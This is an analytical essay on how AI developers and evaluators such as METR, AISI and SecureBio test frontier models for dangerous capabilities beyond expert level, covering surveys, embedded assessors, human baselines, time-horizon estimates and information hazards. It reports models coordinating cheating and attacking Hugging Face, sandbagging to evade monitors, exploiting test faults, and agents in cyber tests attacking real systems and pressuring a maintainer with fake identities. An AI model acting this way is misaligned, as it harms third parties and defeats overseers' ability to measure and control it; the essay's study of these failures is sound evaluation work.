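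Five employees initially gave a higher answer. Anthropic contacted them, and four moved to the lowest answer. The fifth never answered the question directly. METR had no reason to think Anthropic had applied strong pressure, though it saw only summaries of the conversations. It worried that following up only with people who gave concerning answers could bias the result. On the form, Anthropic also described the survey as a main input for ruling the capability out, and asked about abilities "that we don't expect to see".

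METR agreed that the risk was very low, but thought the survey provided little evidence for this. METR relied instead on its own evaluations and on months of public use without a credible report that the model was automating an important field of research. That is reasonable evidence, but much of it came too late to help Anthropic decide whether to release the model.

Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.6* (2026) also concluded that Anthropic was right to release the model but that its process was "breaking down". In another post on the model, Mowshowitz wrote that every other developer's system was worse.

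Better surveys are easy to design. METR recommends neutral wording, more respondents and an answer option for probabilities below 1%. Surveys still work best for tasks the staff do every day. Anthropic's researchers can tell whether a model is replacing a junior colleague, but they are much less able to judge from experience whether it could design a new pathogen, since they don't ask it to.

### Asking forecasters

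Forecasters can draw on more than one company's experience. They can also give an exact probability, and evaluators can later check how accurate the forecasts were. However, outsiders usually haven't used an unreleased model, and the employees who have used it may have a stake in the answer.

People have also struggled to predict how models will do on difficult tasks. AISI expected Zero Energy to hold for much longer than it did, and Irregular predicted the wrong order of difficulty for a set of challenges. Barnett and Thiergart doubt that forecasters can count on an early warning, such as a related but weaker ability that appears first, because the weaker ability and the dangerous one could appear together.

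Forecasts also need tests to check them. If a forecaster gives a 20% chance that next year's models will be able to invent new attacks, someone has to test whether they can. Otherwise, the main way to learn that the forecast was too low would be a real attack.

### Assessors inside the companies

Another option is to let outsiders see what the developer sees. On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had started giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. The six METR staff work in Anthropic's offices with company equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic can require narrow redactions but can't veto their reports. When METR reviewed the staff survey earlier in the year, Anthropic had the right to veto publication but didn't use it.

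Readers still have to take much of the first results on trust. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove details that could speed up other AI developers. METR also said that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, so other specialists who saw it might have disagreed with METR's conclusions.

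On 16 November, OpenAI announced its own program with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Apollo Research, which studies whether models secretly work against their developers, says in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that six of its staff will spend four months at OpenAI. They will look for signs that models try to undermine their own alignment or the controls on them. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's alignment tests.

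Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises the choice of assessors but says the pilot program falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) also finds the pilot much more restrictive than what Altman promised.

The independence of assessors is a further problem. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that METR has too few staff and close social ties to Anthropic's employees, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. METR discloses such ties. Gyges's argument is a serious objection to treating METR as a regulator, but assessors without authority can still find problems and publish them.

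These programs have a more basic limit as substitutes for harder tests. Apollo Research and Transluce are studying alignment at OpenAI, and METR's first report from inside Anthropic concerned the speed of AI research. None of that work measures whether a model can help someone make a weapon. Anthropic also works with SecureBio, which does test for that ability. But if a company stopped building hard tests, even assessors with complete access would find only easier tests, usage records and staff opinions.

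### What the Critical finding changed

The highest thresholds concern abilities above expert level, so a developer that keeps them needs a way to tell when a model reaches them. Those thresholds exist because safeguards that stop novices may not stop everyone. Developers build filters partly from examples of known dangerous material, and a new method of attack may not resemble any of those examples. Barnett and Thiergart similarly argue that training a model to reveal hidden abilities doesn't work for kinds of attack that nobody has examples of.

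A stronger model also attracts more skilled thieves. Capable groups have little reason to steal a model that offers only what their own specialists already know, but Barnett and Thiergart expect such groups to invest heavily in using one that can invent new attacks. In 2025 Stein-Perlman thought no developer was on track to protect its model files from theft by states by the time this would matter most. A higher test result can therefore change which safeguards a developer needs, even if the developer already has some.

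Astra is the best evidence that results above the High level affect decisions in practice. OpenAI had applied the High cybersecurity safeguards to its models since February 2026, but it still slowed Astra's development after the August finding, as Axios reported in *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). It also opened the model's most advanced cybersecurity abilities to only a small group of testers at first.

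The finding wasn't the only cause, since OpenAI attributes a two-week pause in some of its training to the Hugging Face break-in, which did not involve Astra. The finding affected when and how OpenAI released Astra but did not stop the release, which came less than four weeks after OpenAI announced that it couldn't rule out the Critical level.

Critics can also point out that Astra's searches for unknown flaws in real software were better evidence than its benchmark scores. This supports spending the money on a few such searches instead of a large new benchmark, but these searches are still tests above expert level.

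### Novices, experts, states and the model itself

The value of a harder test depends on who would do the harm. If the main fear is a novice making a known biological threat, the critics of harder tests are mostly right. Evaluators still need expert-level tests for smaller models and for models that anyone can download, since some of these may not have reached expert level yet. For the leading models, an additional expert would probably do more good trying to break the safeguards than writing harder questions.

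An expert who wants to create a new threat already has the knowledge that ordinary tests measure. The added risk depends on whether the model helps the expert do something they couldn't do alone. CSIS describes recent work in which researchers used models trained on genomes to generate thousands of candidate viruses that infect bacteria. They made and tested nearly 300, and 16 worked. The project needed skilled researchers, specially adapted models and a laboratory, so it is little evidence of what novices could do. But it is a reason to use harmless tasks above expert level to measure what models can add to an expert's work.

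For states, the value of a very hard test depends on the weapon. Nuclear programs need enriched uranium or other fissile material, specialized facilities and many workers, and a model can't supply these. CSIS cites an argument by the researchers David Allison and Stephen Herzog that AI could still help states that already have civilian nuclear industries. A very hard physics test would measure only a small part of that risk, and monitoring materials and facilities would probably do more to reduce it. Cyberattacks require far fewer physical resources, so a model that finds unknown software flaws could help a state immediately. If a model passes a hard cybersecurity test, that is a strong reason to protect the model files, but a failure provides little reassurance because a state may have better tools and more specialists than the evaluators.

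A model may also cause harm without being told to, as when OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face. A model acting on its own could use abilities that evaluators failed to bring out. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra, when pushed to evade its monitors, could deliberately underperform in tests without being detected. This evidence comes largely from tests in which OpenAI instructed the model to evade monitoring, but it makes failures on hard tests less reassuring.

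Outside assessors are most useful against this last threat. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that the problems behind the break-in arose much earlier in development, so testing finished models could not have caught them. According to a timeline that CSIS cites, models in training had used shared infrastructure to coordinate cheating weeks before the attack. OpenAI fixed the immediate flaws and resumed training, and the models rebuilt their communication channel within days. OpenAI would have learned more about the models' abilities from a harder hacking test, but it already had a warning about their behavior.

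## What to compare a model with when no single expert can do the task

SecureBio can no longer track the best models by their percentile among virologists, because they have outscored every virologist who took the test. Supporters of expert-written questions value such comparisons because policymakers understand them, while supporters of unsolved problems and model-written tests are willing to do without them. A score above expert level may still be comparable to human performance, depending on which humans the tester chooses. A model can outscore the best individual and still do worse than the pooled answers of several individuals, a team that works together, or one person with far more time.

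The comparison should depend on who might misuse the model. A model that outscores individual specialists offers something new to a lone extremist, who can't hire a team. It adds little for a state or a large criminal group unless it is better or cheaper than a team they could hire.

The best individual's score is the easiest baseline to use, since the tester already has everyone's scores, but it tends to rise with the number of people tested. Suppose everyone has a true success rate of 22% on a test of 100 questions. By luck alone, the best of 12 people would score about 29% and the best of 60 about 32%. OpenAI uses the 80th percentile, which reduces this problem, although with 12 scientists that is close to the third-best score.

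### Five experts who work separately

A tester can pool experts by counting a question as solved if any of them got it right. Virologists averaged about 22% on SecureBio's test. If five experts each answer 22% of questions correctly and independently, all five miss about 29% of the questions (0.78⁵), and at least one is right on the other 71%. GPT-6.2 Astra scores about 61%, so it could outscore every individual virologist and still score lower than five of them pooled.

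Five real virologists would probably not reach 71%, because people who trained on the same material tend to miss the same questions. Suppose each has a 70% chance of answering correctly on the same quarter of the questions and a 6% chance on the rest. They still average 22%, but only about 45% of the questions get a correct answer from at least one of the five.

The group also has to recognise the right answer when one of its members gives it. If the five experts are again independent and no two of them ever make the same mistake, a group that adopts any answer two people give, and picks one at random when all five disagree, would score about 39%. Whether Astra beats five virologists therefore depends mostly on how well they recognise a colleague's correct answer, which SecureBio's test doesn't measure.

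The 71% is an upper limit for experts whose knowledge overlaps, but five people chosen for their different knowledge might cover more. The tester should also decide whether to give the model five attempts, because with fewer the pool has an advantage unrelated to knowledge.

Anthropic's BioMysteryBench has a pooled baseline, in which panels of up to five experts solved 77% of the tasks between them. Five independent people who each solved only a quarter of the tasks would together reach about the same figure, so a pooled score is weak evidence of how well any one expert did.

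### Teams that work together

Members of a team can correct each other and combine partial knowledge, so they may solve problems that none of them could solve alone. They can also do worse than the pool if a confident member talks the others out of the right answer. None of the dangerous capability tests described so far appears to have a published score from a human team, so testers need another comparison.

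Hacking competitions are an obvious source of team scores to compare a model with, since organizers publish the results. But a team can split a list of separate challenges among its members, so its score partly reflects its size. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* similarly treats solving 1,000 one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, because many people could work on the problems in parallel. A better comparison would use one long attack in which each step depends on the last.

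Professional security testers carry out such attacks, but usually on a client's network and under a confidential contract, so their results are hard to compare with a model's. An evaluator could instead hire a team to attack a cyber range. At $1,000 per person per day, five people working for ten days would cost $50,000. That is modest compared with the cost of the five months AISI spent building Zero Energy, and it would help show whether human experts are unable to complete the range or just haven't tried.

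Testers can use laboratory records of what a group did and how long it took, without paying anyone to repeat the work. *LabBench* does this when it compares an agent's choices with a laboratory's decisions. Elapsed time is a poor measure of difficulty, though, because a month in the records may include three weeks of waiting for cells to grow or equipment to arrive, and the group may also have been working on other projects.

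### Two hours, eight hours and thirty-two

RE-Bench, which METR released in November 2024, is the best-known comparison of people and agents at different time budgets. It has seven environments, each an open-ended machine-learning task with a numerical score. In one, participants repair a language model that has a damaged component, and in another they use small experiments to predict the best way to train a larger model. METR collected 71 eight-hour attempts by 61 experts.

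With a total budget of two hours per environment, the best agents scored four times as high as the people. At eight hours, the people were narrowly ahead, and at 32 hours they scored twice as high as the best agent. The agents could write and test solutions more than ten times faster than the people, but the people benefited more from extra time.

The 32-hour result is a pooled baseline, though. It takes the best score from several separate attempts, and nobody worked on a task for 32 hours. Pooling is fairer here than in virology, because the numerical scores show which attempt was best. But one person with 32 hours might have done better by building on earlier work, or worse by getting stuck on a bad idea, and RE-Bench doesn't show which. The people were also allowed to use language models, as *WeirdML Time Horizons* points out.

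Agents have since improved greatly on these tasks. METR now includes five of them, each with a pass mark, in a larger set of software tasks. In a March analysis of that set, METR (2026) reported that Claude Opus 4.5 passed one of the five on every attempt and each of the other four on between 0% and 50% of attempts. Claude Opus 4.6 passed three of those four every time and the other 86% of the time. These are pass rates rather than scores at matched budgets, so they don't repeat the 2024 comparison. But they make it doubtful that people would still be far ahead at 32 hours.

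A newer experiment compares models by how much human time they save. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours to speed up a program that fine-tunes a model. METR randomly assigned each participant either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. The Fable 5 group matched the other group's eight-hour result after about 4.4 hours, which is about 1.8 times as fast. Testers could use this design for a task that nobody can do alone, since every participant has a model's help. However, the pilot covers only one task and doesn't show how either group compares with people working without a model.

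It is also not obvious that a person and a model should be matched by hours. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* describes tests in which models could use up to 50 million tokens per attempt. Models solved about 8% of the tasks only after AISI raised the limit from 10 million. At the higher limit, an average attempt cost about $10. A specialist paid $200 an hour would cost $6,400 for 32 hours, enough for 640 such attempts. Matching budgets by money will therefore often give a very different result from matching them by time.

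### METR's time horizon

METR uses human working time to measure difficulty, so it can express a model's ability in hours. It pays professionals with about five years' experience on average to do each task as fast as they can. For tasks that at least one of them completes, it takes the geometric mean of the successful times, which gives less weight to very slow attempts than an ordinary average does. It then runs the model on the same tasks and fits a curve to the results:

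P(model succeeds) = σ(β(log h − log t))

Here t is the time a human takes to do the task, and h is the model's 50% time horizon, the task length at which it has a 50% chance of success. The slope, β, determines how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The function σ turns the result into a probability, as in the statistical model of question difficulty described earlier.

A two-hour horizon means that a model succeeds in about half of its attempts at two-hour tasks overall, not that it has an even chance on each one. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The people METR times are also new to each task, like a freelancer on the first day, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean that the model can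 replace an employee for two hours.

METR's estimates become much less precise for the strongest models. Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours (Cotra, 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). A later estimate put the upper end at about 60 hours.

The main reason is a shortage of long tasks. In January, METR (2026) expanded its set from 170 tasks to 228 and the number that take eight hours or more from 14 to 31, but none takes more than 30 hours. With the slope that fits Opus 4.6, a model with a 12-hour horizon would complete about 37% of 30-hour tasks, and a model with a 60-hour horizon about 60%. If the set had ten tasks of that length, the measured rate could easily be wrong by 30 percentage points, which is more than the difference between the two models.

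Results on easy tasks can then distort the estimate. When METR changed Opus 4.6's data so that the model succeeded on every task shorter than 15 minutes, its estimated horizon fell from 12 hours to nine, even though the altered results were better. The real data gave a longer horizon because a few failures on easy tasks flatten the fitted curve, so it falls to 50% success at a longer task length.

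Cheating adds another uncertainty. METR (2026) found that GPT-5.6 Sol exploited faults in the tests more often than any public model it had run with the same agent software. GPT-5.6 Sol's horizon depends almost entirely on how METR treats the attempts in which the model cheated.

| Model | Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Standard method | About 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |
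| GPT-5.6 Sol | Counted as failure (standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Counted as success | More than 270 hours | Not given |

METR doesn't consider any of the three figures for Sol robust, and by May 2026 it was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. AISI had the same trouble with its cyber tasks. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 succeeded almost every time on the longest tasks, even when limited to 2.5 million tokens. Without the limit, AISI could no longer have calculated a reliable horizon.

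On 20 November, METR published an update with much longer tasks, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of the tasks models can finish is doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

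Those hours apply to tasks like those in METR's set. Faisal also describes an analysis by the investor Ramez Naam, who used internal data that OpenAI and Google DeepMind published. Naam estimated the horizon at an 80% success rate on the companies' real work to be about nine minutes for Google and, after an adjustment, 16 minutes for OpenAI. Extrapolating from METR's chart gave figures 33 and 41 times higher.

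### Timed attempts and guesses

METR could tighten its estimates by timing people on more long tasks, but this is expensive. The earlier figure of $640,000 for two attempts at each of fifty 32-hour tasks assumes that every attempt succeeds. METR only uses the times of successful attempts, so it would need more attempts if some failed. The cost would pass $1 million if more than about 36% of attempts failed, or if specialists charged more than about $312 an hour. Replacing each person with a team of five would raise the minimum from 3,200 hours of work to 16,000, at a cost of $3.2 million.

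The alternative is to ask experts how long a task would take. METR already does this when nobody has attempted or completed a task, and Faisal reports that most of the human times in the November set are estimates. AISI's figure of 20 hours for The Last Ones is also an estimate.

METR compared expert estimates with timed attempts on tasks that had both an estimate and a successful attempt. It found that 80% of the estimates were within a factor of four of the task's true length. For a task estimated at 32 hours, that range runs from 8 to 128 hours. Of the individual timed attempts, 80% were within a factor of about three, so a single attempt is only slightly more accurate than an estimate. Repeating the attempts gives timing a larger advantage, since averaging four would narrow the factor to about 1.65.

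Even that range may be too narrow for the hardest tasks. METR could only check estimates on tasks that somebody had finished, which excludes tasks beyond any single expert. The longest estimates in a set are also likely to be too high, because a task can rank near the top either by being long or by being overestimated. METR's tentative correction for these errors would reduce Opus 4.6's horizon from 12 hours to about seven and a half.

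By contrast, if METR leaves out failed human attempts, a hard task that only the fastest people finish looks shorter than it is. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that including failures raises models' horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would raise or lower those horizons by a factor of 2.3.

The rate of growth is much more reliable. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of ErnestScribbler's analysis, because an error that affects all tasks equally raises or lowers every model's horizon together. An error that grows with difficulty would distort the growth rate. For example, if METR gave the harder tasks to stronger people, the times for those tasks would be too short compared with those for easy tasks, and the true horizon would be growing faster than it appears.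 ErnestScribbler couldn't test this without more data from METR.

So estimated times are good enough to show that models are improving quickly, but not to show that a model falls below a threshold stated in human hours. A cheap compromise would be to time several people on a random sample of the long tasks and use the results to correct the other estimates. *WeirdML Time Horizons* instead has a language model estimate how long each task would take a typical AI researcher. This costs almost nothing, but a model may estimate human times poorly for the same reasons that it does poorly on some tasks.

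### Comparisons without a human score

Testers can also infer a task's difficulty from which models fail it, using the kind of statistical model that Marro and colleagues applied to mathematics. No person has to attempt the task, so the method still works on tasks too hard for any expert. The resulting scale has no natural unit, so it can show that one task is harder for models than another, but not how long either would take a person.

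*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) relates this kind of scale to human time, using results for 26 AI systems on METR's 228 tasks. Between about two and 30 minutes, tasks that take people longer are hardly any harder for AI systems, but above that range difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Progress from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than progress from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. A tester could extrapolate this relationship to tasks that no person has done, but it might flatten again beyond the measured range.

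Indexes that combine many tests can compare models without measuring how long humans take. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that Astra scored 166 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, two points more than Claude Fable 5.1 and four more than GPT-5.6 Sol. The order depends on the subject. Astra set a record of 170 in mathematics but scored 164 in software engineering, where Fable 5.1 scored 167. A developer worried about cyberattacks would learn more from the software score than from the overall one.

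Hong tested models on Epoch's own work and showed that a model's rank among other models doesn't determine how it compares with people. That method suggests another way to relate a score to human standards, which is to have specialists judge whether they would accept the model's work. The specialists don't have to do the task themselves, so a hard task takes little more effort to judge than an easy one.

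In its November update, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and had its staff judge the designs. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the staff didn't consider any of the designs useful, although they called Claude Opus 5.5's level "borderline above the bar". This method works as long as specialists can recognise good work they couldn't have produced. It would be least reliable for a new biological threat, because nobody could safely try the idea the specialists were judging.

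## Whether very hard hazardous tasks can be written and stored safely

Nobody can safely try out a new biological threat, and even a written description of one could be dangerous. *Information Hazards*, by the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2011), defines an information hazard as a risk that spreading true information will cause harm or enable someone to cause it. Bostrom argues that people easily overlook these risks because they are often subtler than physical dangers. People also tend to presume that discovering and sharing knowledge is good, so anyone who wants to keep a finding secret has to justify the secrecy.

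*Types of information hazards*, a summary of Bostrom's categories, includes three that apply to tests. A data hazard comes from specific information, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. An idea hazard comes from a general idea, even without the details. An attention hazard comes from drawing attention to a dangerous idea or data, even if it is already known.

A test at expert level mostly contains known facts. Someone who stole the Virology Capabilities Test would learn little that a virologist couldn't tell them, and SecureBio left out the material it considered too hazardous. Above expert level, a tester who wants an answer key may have to discover something dangerous that specialists don't know. The tester can avoid this by posing a question without a known answer, but a model that succeeds will then make the discovery.

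| Part of the test | Hazard at expert level | Hazard above expert level |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Describes a problem that specialists already face | May suggest a kind of attack nobody has tried |
| Answer key | Collects known solutions in one place | May itself be a new and dangerous finding |
| Model's transcript | Repeats or organizes known advice | May contain a discovery that the tester didn't foresee |
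| Published score | Shows attackers which model could replace a specialist | Shows them that a new attack is possible, and which model to steal |

The transcript is the hardest part to control, because nobody knows what it will contain until the test has run. When specialists at SecureBio questioned GPT-5.6 Sol with its outer safeguards turned off, its answers occasionally included potentially hazardous information about viral mutations.

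Very hard tasks can also make agents more dangerous to test. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a cyber test in July in which agents acted against real people and organizations in 10 of 122 runs. In some runs, a faulty prompt had made the task seem unsolvable to the agent within the intended limits. AISI thinks nearly impossible tasks make models more likely to break the rules, though agents sometimes did so even when they had what they needed to solve the task properly. Testers working above expert level often don't know whether a task is possible, so they can't easily avoid this problem.

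### Harmless substitutes

Testers can avoid much of the hazard by using proxy tasks. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026) lists several biology tests, some closer to a threat than others. One concerns phages, viruses that infect only bacteria, and another concerns the shell of AAV, a virus that doctors use in gene therapy and that isn't known to cause disease. A third concerns how coronaviruses enter cells, which is much closer to what an attacker might care about.

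Harmless proxies are less valid because skill at them may not carry over to the hazardous task. Barnett and Thiergart point out that a tester can predict a model's performance on tasks drawn from the same set, but not how well an ability transfers to a different context. For example, phages grow overnight in a dish, while a virus that infects people may behave differently in a dish than in the body. A model could therefore be good at improving phages but bad at the hazardous version of the task.

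Developers can widen this gap by removing hazardous material from a model's training data. AISI found in October 2026 that such filtering was effective and selective in protein models that anyone can download, but might not survive further training. A filtered model could do well with harmless organisms and badly with dangerous ones, so the proxy would overstate what the model can do now. But the proxy might be a good guide to what the model could do after retraining.

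Testers can estimate how much validity a proxy loses by pairing harmless tasks with hazardous ones at expert level, where the hazardous tasks mostly restate known facts. If the two sets rank 20 models in nearly the same order, testers have some reason to trust harder proxies of the same kind. The rankings could still diverge above expert level, and testers couldn't check this without creating the harder hazardous tasks.

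A close proxy also isn't completely harmless, because its solution may be useful to an attacker. On a task about evading DNA order screening, SecureBio found that an early variant of GPT-6.2 Astra sometimes replaced the dangerous sequence with a harmless one and then kept helping. SecureBio warned that this help could still transfer to harmful sequences. A distant proxy such as unsolved mathematics is much safer, but it predicts less about the hazardous skill.

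### Splitting, hiding and isolating the tasks

Test builders can divide a task among several authors so that none of them knows the whole. This protects against a single careless or malicious author, but nobody can then check whether the complete task makes sense. A model that solves the task will put the parts together in its transcript, so the builders need to protect the transcript as carefully as if one person had written everything.

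Test developers can also keep the questions private, which prevents models from training on them and makes them harder for attackers to get. But outsiders then can't find mistakes in the answer key or repeat the test. The protection also weakens as more people get access. Suppose each person has a 1% chance per year of leaking the questions. The chance of at least one leak within five years is then about 40% with ten people and about 14% with three. But three people may be too few to write the tasks, review them and provide a human baseline.

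Isolated computers help contain the transcript and anything the model builds. However, a real attacker can search the literature and download tools, so a model tested without internet access may score lower than it would in an attacker's hands. AISI kept internet access on in its July test for this reason.

Isolation can also fail without anyone noticing. Irregular acknowledges in *Addressing Recent Incidents* that some of its tests had internet access by mistake, which led some models to attack real systems. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic has resumed the tests in which its models attacked real companies*, malicious code from one of Anthropic's tests reached the public internet while everyone involved believed it was contained. Fifteen systems downloaded the code, including one at a security firm whose scanner then ran it. If the test had produced a description of a new biological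 threat, nobody could have recalled it.

Models can also learn about the tester from inside an isolated environment. In an experiment AISI reported in April 2026, an agent in a sandbox identified AISI by name, inferred who was operating it and reconstructed a timeline of some of AISI's research. This affects a test's validity as well as its security, because a model that recognizes an evaluator may behave differently.

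### OpenAI's search for new biological threats

OpenAI combined several of these protections in its pilot exercise with GPT-6.2 Astra. Two pandemic experts used short, open-ended prompts to seek non-public information about biological threats from a version of the model without safeguards. Nobody had to write a hazardous question or an answer key, so the main hazard was the transcript.

The experts worked in a secure environment, and the testing group shared no details with anyone else. OpenAI explained that publishing specific findings could draw attention to harmful biological insights, a risk Bostrom calls an attention hazard. It published only the overall verdict from the experts' internal report, which Turner quotes: the model "shows weakness in our tests of open-ended biological threat ideation".

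Outsiders can learn from this that two qualified people looked for dangerous ideas and were unimpressed overall. But OpenAI's description omits how many prompts the experts tried, how long they spent, whether they agreed, and what they would have counted as a dangerous idea. The word "weakness" is also ambiguous, because a model that produced 99 useless ideas and one workable one would be weak on average but still dangerous.

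The verdict is less reassuring if dangerous models would often receive it too. Suppose an outsider initially puts the chance that the model can invent serious threats at 20%, and suppose the experts would call 95% of harmless models weak. If they would also call 10% of dangerous models weak, the outsider's estimate should fall to about 3% after the verdict. If they would call half of dangerous models weak, it should fall only to about 12%. The second case is plausible, since short prompts may not bring out a model's full ability and the model may underperform on purpose. Outsiders can't tell which case is closer to the truth.

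Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that it is very hard to tell whether evaluators investigated well when they publish only a high-level judgment. The paper is about the risk of losing control of AI, where the evidence is mostly less hazardous than in biology, but its proposed standard doesn't require publishing everything. In its report on the Hugging Face break-in, METR described its methods in an appendix and withheld its prompts and code.

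OpenAI could similarly publish the number of prompts, the hours spent and the criteria for a concerning idea without revealing any biology. It could also have the experts rate ideas from this model, an older model and human specialists without knowing the source of each, and publish only the ratings. If the experts rated the human specialists' ideas no higher than the older model's, their verdict on the new model would mean little. Collecting the specialists' ideas would add some hazard, but OpenAI could limit them to threats the testing group already knows about.

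### When a test finds a real software flaw

In cybersecurity, testers can often make a dangerous discovery harmless by telling the people who can fix it. Under coordinated disclosure, testers report a flaw privately to the software's maintainers and give them time to fix it, often about 90 days. They publish the details only after a fix is available or the deadline has passed. After that, they can no longer use the flaw to test whether models can find unknown flaws, but they can still use it to test whether models can exploit known ones.

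GPT-6 Astra found two new flaws during a test of known ones, so testers of the strongest models need a plan for disclosing new flaws even if they aren't looking for any.

Finding flaws is now much faster than fixing them, so an evaluator may hold many unpatched ones. Suppose an evaluator holds 1,000, and other people independently find 1% of these each month. Within three months, others will know about 30 of them. The number could be higher if attackers use models similar to the evaluator's. A thief who broke into the evaluator's systems could get all 1,000.

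Evaluators can reduce this risk by reporting the most serious flaws first and deleting working exploits once they have confirmed them. Deleting an exploit makes the result harder for others to check, but a reviewer could confirm the exploit beforehand. Evaluators could also stop searching when the maintainers fall behind. This would leave the model's full ability unmeasured, but 50 confirmed flaws in hardened systems are probably enough to show that the model needs strong safeguards.

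Disclosure also works for flaws in a model's safeguards. AISI and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) explored this use in 2025. When SecureBio tested an early variant of GPT-6.2 Astra with its external biology filters off, the model refused only 2.1% of requests on the DNA-screening task. Earlier models had refused all of them under similar conditions. SecureBio told OpenAI, which supplied an updated variant that refused every request. SecureBio published its account on 2 December, about two weeks after the model's release.

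A dangerous discovery in biology may remain dangerous for much longer than one in software, because nobody can patch the human body and a vaccine or treatment may take years to develop. A tester could warn a government or the companies that screen DNA orders, but each warning would spread the information further.

### How AISI secured its testing environment

The July incident forced AISI to change how it runs its own tests. In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and created fake identities to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused. AISI detected unusual traffic on 28 July, stopped the runs within about an hour and found no evidence of real-world harm. It also notified GitHub, which hosted the project, and contacted others affected.

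Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 unsanctioned actions. GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. According to OpenAI, one of those two was an attempt to make a server in the test environment reachable from the public internet.

The incident also made the results less reliable. One agent left public instructions that later agents found and used, so those runs weren't independent.

AISI paused its highest-risk cyber tests and promised to make three changes before resuming them. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (AISI, 2026), published on 1 October, reports that AISI, with support from the NCSC, tightened controls on internet access, introduced real-time monitoring, and reassessed the design of its tests and their environments. AISI was then able to resume most of its testing, though it describes the changes as a first phase.

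These changes affect what the tests can measure. Monitoring that blocks a suspicious action may also stop a run before the model has shown what it can do. Tighter internet controls make the tests less like real attacks, although AISI hopes to keep them realistic enough by controlling access in detail instead of cutting it off. The pause also meant that AISI's riskiest cyber tests were suspended when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra.

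### Whether to write the most dangerous tasks at all

The main argument against writing some tasks is that a leak could be permanent and the result may not be worth the risk. A tester who invents a new threat as an answer key creates a hazard, and if the developer would apply its strongest safeguards anyway, the result changes no decision. Not writing such tasks was an easy choice in 2025, when Heidecke thought that models could not yet create entirely new threats (Fortune, 2025). Models have improved greatly since then, so the choice is harder now.

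The argument for writing the tasks is that not knowing whether a model has a dangerous capability is worse than risking a leak. A leaked task exposes one dangerous idea, while a model released with weak safeguards could help many people find others. Attackers can also ask a model dangerous questions before evaluators decide whether it is ethical to ask them. OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* says it isn't acceptable to wait for a biological attack before deciding how strong safeguards should be. That is a good reason to act early, but not necessarily to write the tasks, because a developer could instead assume the model has the capability and set safeguards accordingly.

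The case for refusing to write a task is strongest when the author would have to invent a new biological threat. Testers can usually avoid this by combining proxy tasks with open-ended questioning, as OpenAI did. They can also stop a run as soon as it shows that the model has the capability, since they don't need a finished design. Stopping early leaves some doubt about whether the model's idea would have worked, but a developer can respond by applying stronger safeguards. Testers have a better reason to continue in software, because maintainers can fix the flaws a run uncovers.

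### Who could hold the tasks

Developers already have versions of their models without safeguards and can run tests without sending hazardous material elsewhere. But they have a commercial interest in the result, and their staff would choose what to publish. Specialist nonprofits such as SecureBio are more independent, though they probably can't protect their systems against a determined state as well as a government could.

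Governments with classified facilities seem best suited to handle the most dangerous biology tasks. They can vet staff, punish leaks and compare a model's output with secret intelligence about real threats. AISI argued in 2024 that state-backed evaluators are uniquely able to use such information when assessing national security risks. A government could also limit access to a few people and have a separate cleared team check their work.

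Secrecy creates its own problems for governments. International law bans biological weapons, and other countries might suspect that a classified collection of new biological threats was part of a weapons program. An intelligence agency that learned of an unpatched software flaw might prefer to use it instead of reporting it. Even an innocent secret can cause distrust, as the NSA's unexplained elliptic-curve seeds did for more than two decades.

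Bringing the model and the task together also creates a security risk. If the developer sends a model with its safeguards off to the government facility, thieves could steal it from there too. If the government sends its questions to the developer's servers, the questions and answers leave the facility. Moving the model is probably safer for biology, provided the developer supplies it on encrypted hardware that the facility never connects to a network.

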